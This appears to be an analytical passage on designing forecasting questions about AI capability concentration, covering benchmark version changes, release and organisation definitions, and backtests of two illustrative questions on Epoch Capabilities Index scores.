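GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 53 on a later one. A question on whether Astra would score at least 60 could have resolved either way, depending on the version. Naming the version solves this only if Artificial Analysis keeps testing new models on it. If a question runs longer than a few months, its rules also need to cover a change of version, for example by measuring the leader's lead relative to two older models scored on both versions.

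Epoch AI re-estimates every ECI score when it adds results, so a model's score can change without anyone testing the model again. A question should therefore set a cutoff date for which models count and a later date for reading their scores. The person resolving it should save the table on the later date, because Epoch AI may not keep old copies. Kalshi ignores revisions made after a contract expires, which is sensible but requires proof of what the page showed at expiry.

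It also matters which copy of the data is saved. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from the file Arena offers for download. Arena's staff then added the model by hand.

Late and missing estimates affect compute counts most. Epoch AI reports that it has compute figures for only 44 of the about 70 notable base models it knows of from 2023, so a count for that year could still rise years later. Allowing two months for late results helps, and the rules should exclude any model without a score by then.

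Nobody should be able to remove a model afterwards because its score looks wrong. When yaroslavvb traced the best open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, he left out Solar Mini, a small model that scored above stronger ones of its time. Leaving it out is reasonable in a historical analysis, but a forecaster couldn't have predicted that choice.

Forecasting questions need to define "release" because the measures treat restricted models differently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public, which excludes models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's table is broader and includes at least one Google DeepMind system marked "unreleased". A question based on the ECI must specify whether such a model can set the frontier.

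Forecasting questions also need to define "organisation". Another of Kalshi's contracts defines it as a group that has created a large language model, which doesn't settle how to count two such groups after they merge. Epoch AI credits Zhipu's GLM-4.6 jointly to Zhipu and Tsinghua University, so someone counting the names it lists would find one developer too many. The best test is ultimate control, meaning who can appoint a majority of the board or hold most of the votes. Under this test, Google and Anthropic are separate developers despite Google's stake, but they would count as one if Google bought a majority of Anthropic's votes.

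### Two questions written out in full

The following questions are illustrations. No forecasting site is running them.

Illustration A: *On 30 June 2027, how many separately controlled organisations will have a model within 8 points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

- The scores are the unrounded best estimates in Epoch AI's downloadable table at 12:00 UTC on 31 August 2027. The person resolving the question saves a public copy at that time.
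- A model counts if its version release date is no later than 30 June 2027 and any member of the public could buy access to it or download it on that day. National restrictions and identity checks don't disqualify it. A model open only to chosen partners doesn't count, even as the leader.
- OpenAI's Pro versions and similar products count. Each organisation is represented by its highest-scoring model.
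- Two developers are one organisation if the same person or company controls most of the votes in both on 30 June. Supply contracts, minority stakes and a shared government don't combine them. A joint model counts for whichever partner controls its weights, or for neither if no partner does.
- If Epoch AI changes the scale, "8 points" becomes 40% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now 20 points apart. If either model is missing, the question is void.
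- If the table is unavailable on 31 August, the latest public copy made after 30 June replaces it. If none exists, the question is void.

Illustration B: *On 30 June 2027, how many days will have passed since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model?*

- The source, dates, rules on availability and provisions for a closed source are the same as in illustration A.
- The best open-weight model is the one with the highest score among those whose weights anyone could download by 30 June, under any licence.
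- The clock starts on the version release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. An announcement doesn't start it.
- Margins of error don't matter, and nobody may exclude a model for having a surprising score. If no closed model has reached the level, the answer is zero.

### Running them on past dates

The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 are enough to try illustration A on four dates. The counts below are minimums because they use Grok 4 for xAI and V3.2 for DeepSeek. A later model from either developer would add one to the count if it scored high enough.

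| Date | Leader's score | Within 5 points | Within 8 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 154.19 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 31 March 2026 | 157.73 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 22 April 2026 | 157.73 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The count rose from three to seven in about three weeks, as Meta, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba released better models. The next day it fell to five because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left Alibaba and Zhipu just over 9 points behind. A single resolution date is therefore a poor choice for this measure. The median of the counts on six month-ends would depend much less on which developer released a model last.

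The count of developers depends as much on the width of the band as on the date. At the end of 2025, a 5-point band contained OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and widening it to 10 points added xAI and four Chinese developers. DeepSeek was inside the 8-point band by 0.27 points, and a routine re-estimation can move a score by more than that. Excluding OpenAI's Pro versions would have lowered the leader's score to 153.72 and put Alibaba inside the band by 0.09 points.

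The treatment of restricted models affects the count most. On 22 April, Anthropic's partners already had access to Mythos Preview, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. If that model had set the frontier, the count would have been four instead of seven at the central estimate, six at the low end of the interval, and one (Anthropic) at the high end.

Even a model's release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus a version release date of 31 March and a publication date of 1 April. With a 10-point band, using the publication date would have reduced the number of frontier developers counted on 31 March from five to four.

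The same data give these results for illustration B, where the lags are also minimums because an earlier closed model might have been good enough:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Closed model already at that level | Lag under the draft rule | Lag when the open-weight model came out | Lag with a 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3, from 16 April 2025 | 259 days | 229 days | 146 days |
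| 31 March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5, from 7 August 2025 | 236 days | 173 days | 236 days |
| 22 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025 | 155 days | 153 days | 155 days |

The last column treats models within one point of each other as equal, as Epoch AI did when it compared the two countries. o3 was only 0.81 points above DeepSeek-V3.2, so the December lag starts from GPT-5 instead and is almost four months shorter. The lag fell throughout under the draft rule, but with the tolerance it rose by three months before falling again. Either rule is acceptable, but a forecaster needs to know which one applies.

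Measuring the lag from a model's announcement instead of its release would have changed the December answer in the other direction. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, nearly four months before releasing it, so the lag would have been 376 days.

The choice of index matters too. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, against CAISI's six.

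### What an answer would be worth

If illustration A resolves at seven, at least seven organisations would have a publicly available model about as close to the leader as GPT-5 was to GPT-5.5. No single company could then keep everyone else from that level of capability. But a count doesn't show how evenly the seven share chips and customers.

A low count is harder to interpret without the lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the count fell from seven to five overnight, but Kimi K2.6's lag grew only from 155 days to 156. If the count fell and the lag then grew for six months, that would be better evidence that followers were dropping out than either change alone.

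Both answers come from the ECI, so a flaw in the index could distort both. Estimates of compute use are more independent of the index because they rely on data about chips, power and spending. A third question could ask what share of the world's operational AI compute the two largest users will have at the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If the count stayed at seven, the lag at five months and the compute share at 20%, there would be little sign of growing concentration. If the count and lag stayed the same but the share rose to 50%, seven developers would still have similar models, but two of them could run far more copies and experiments than the rest.

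It is also worth asking forecasters directly for the probability that two of these outcomes happen together, because separate forecasts don't determine it. Someone might give a 30% chance that the count falls to three or fewer and a 30% chance that two users have over 40% of the compute. The chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on whether the same events would cause them. Someone worried about concentrated power has most reason to fear both happening together.
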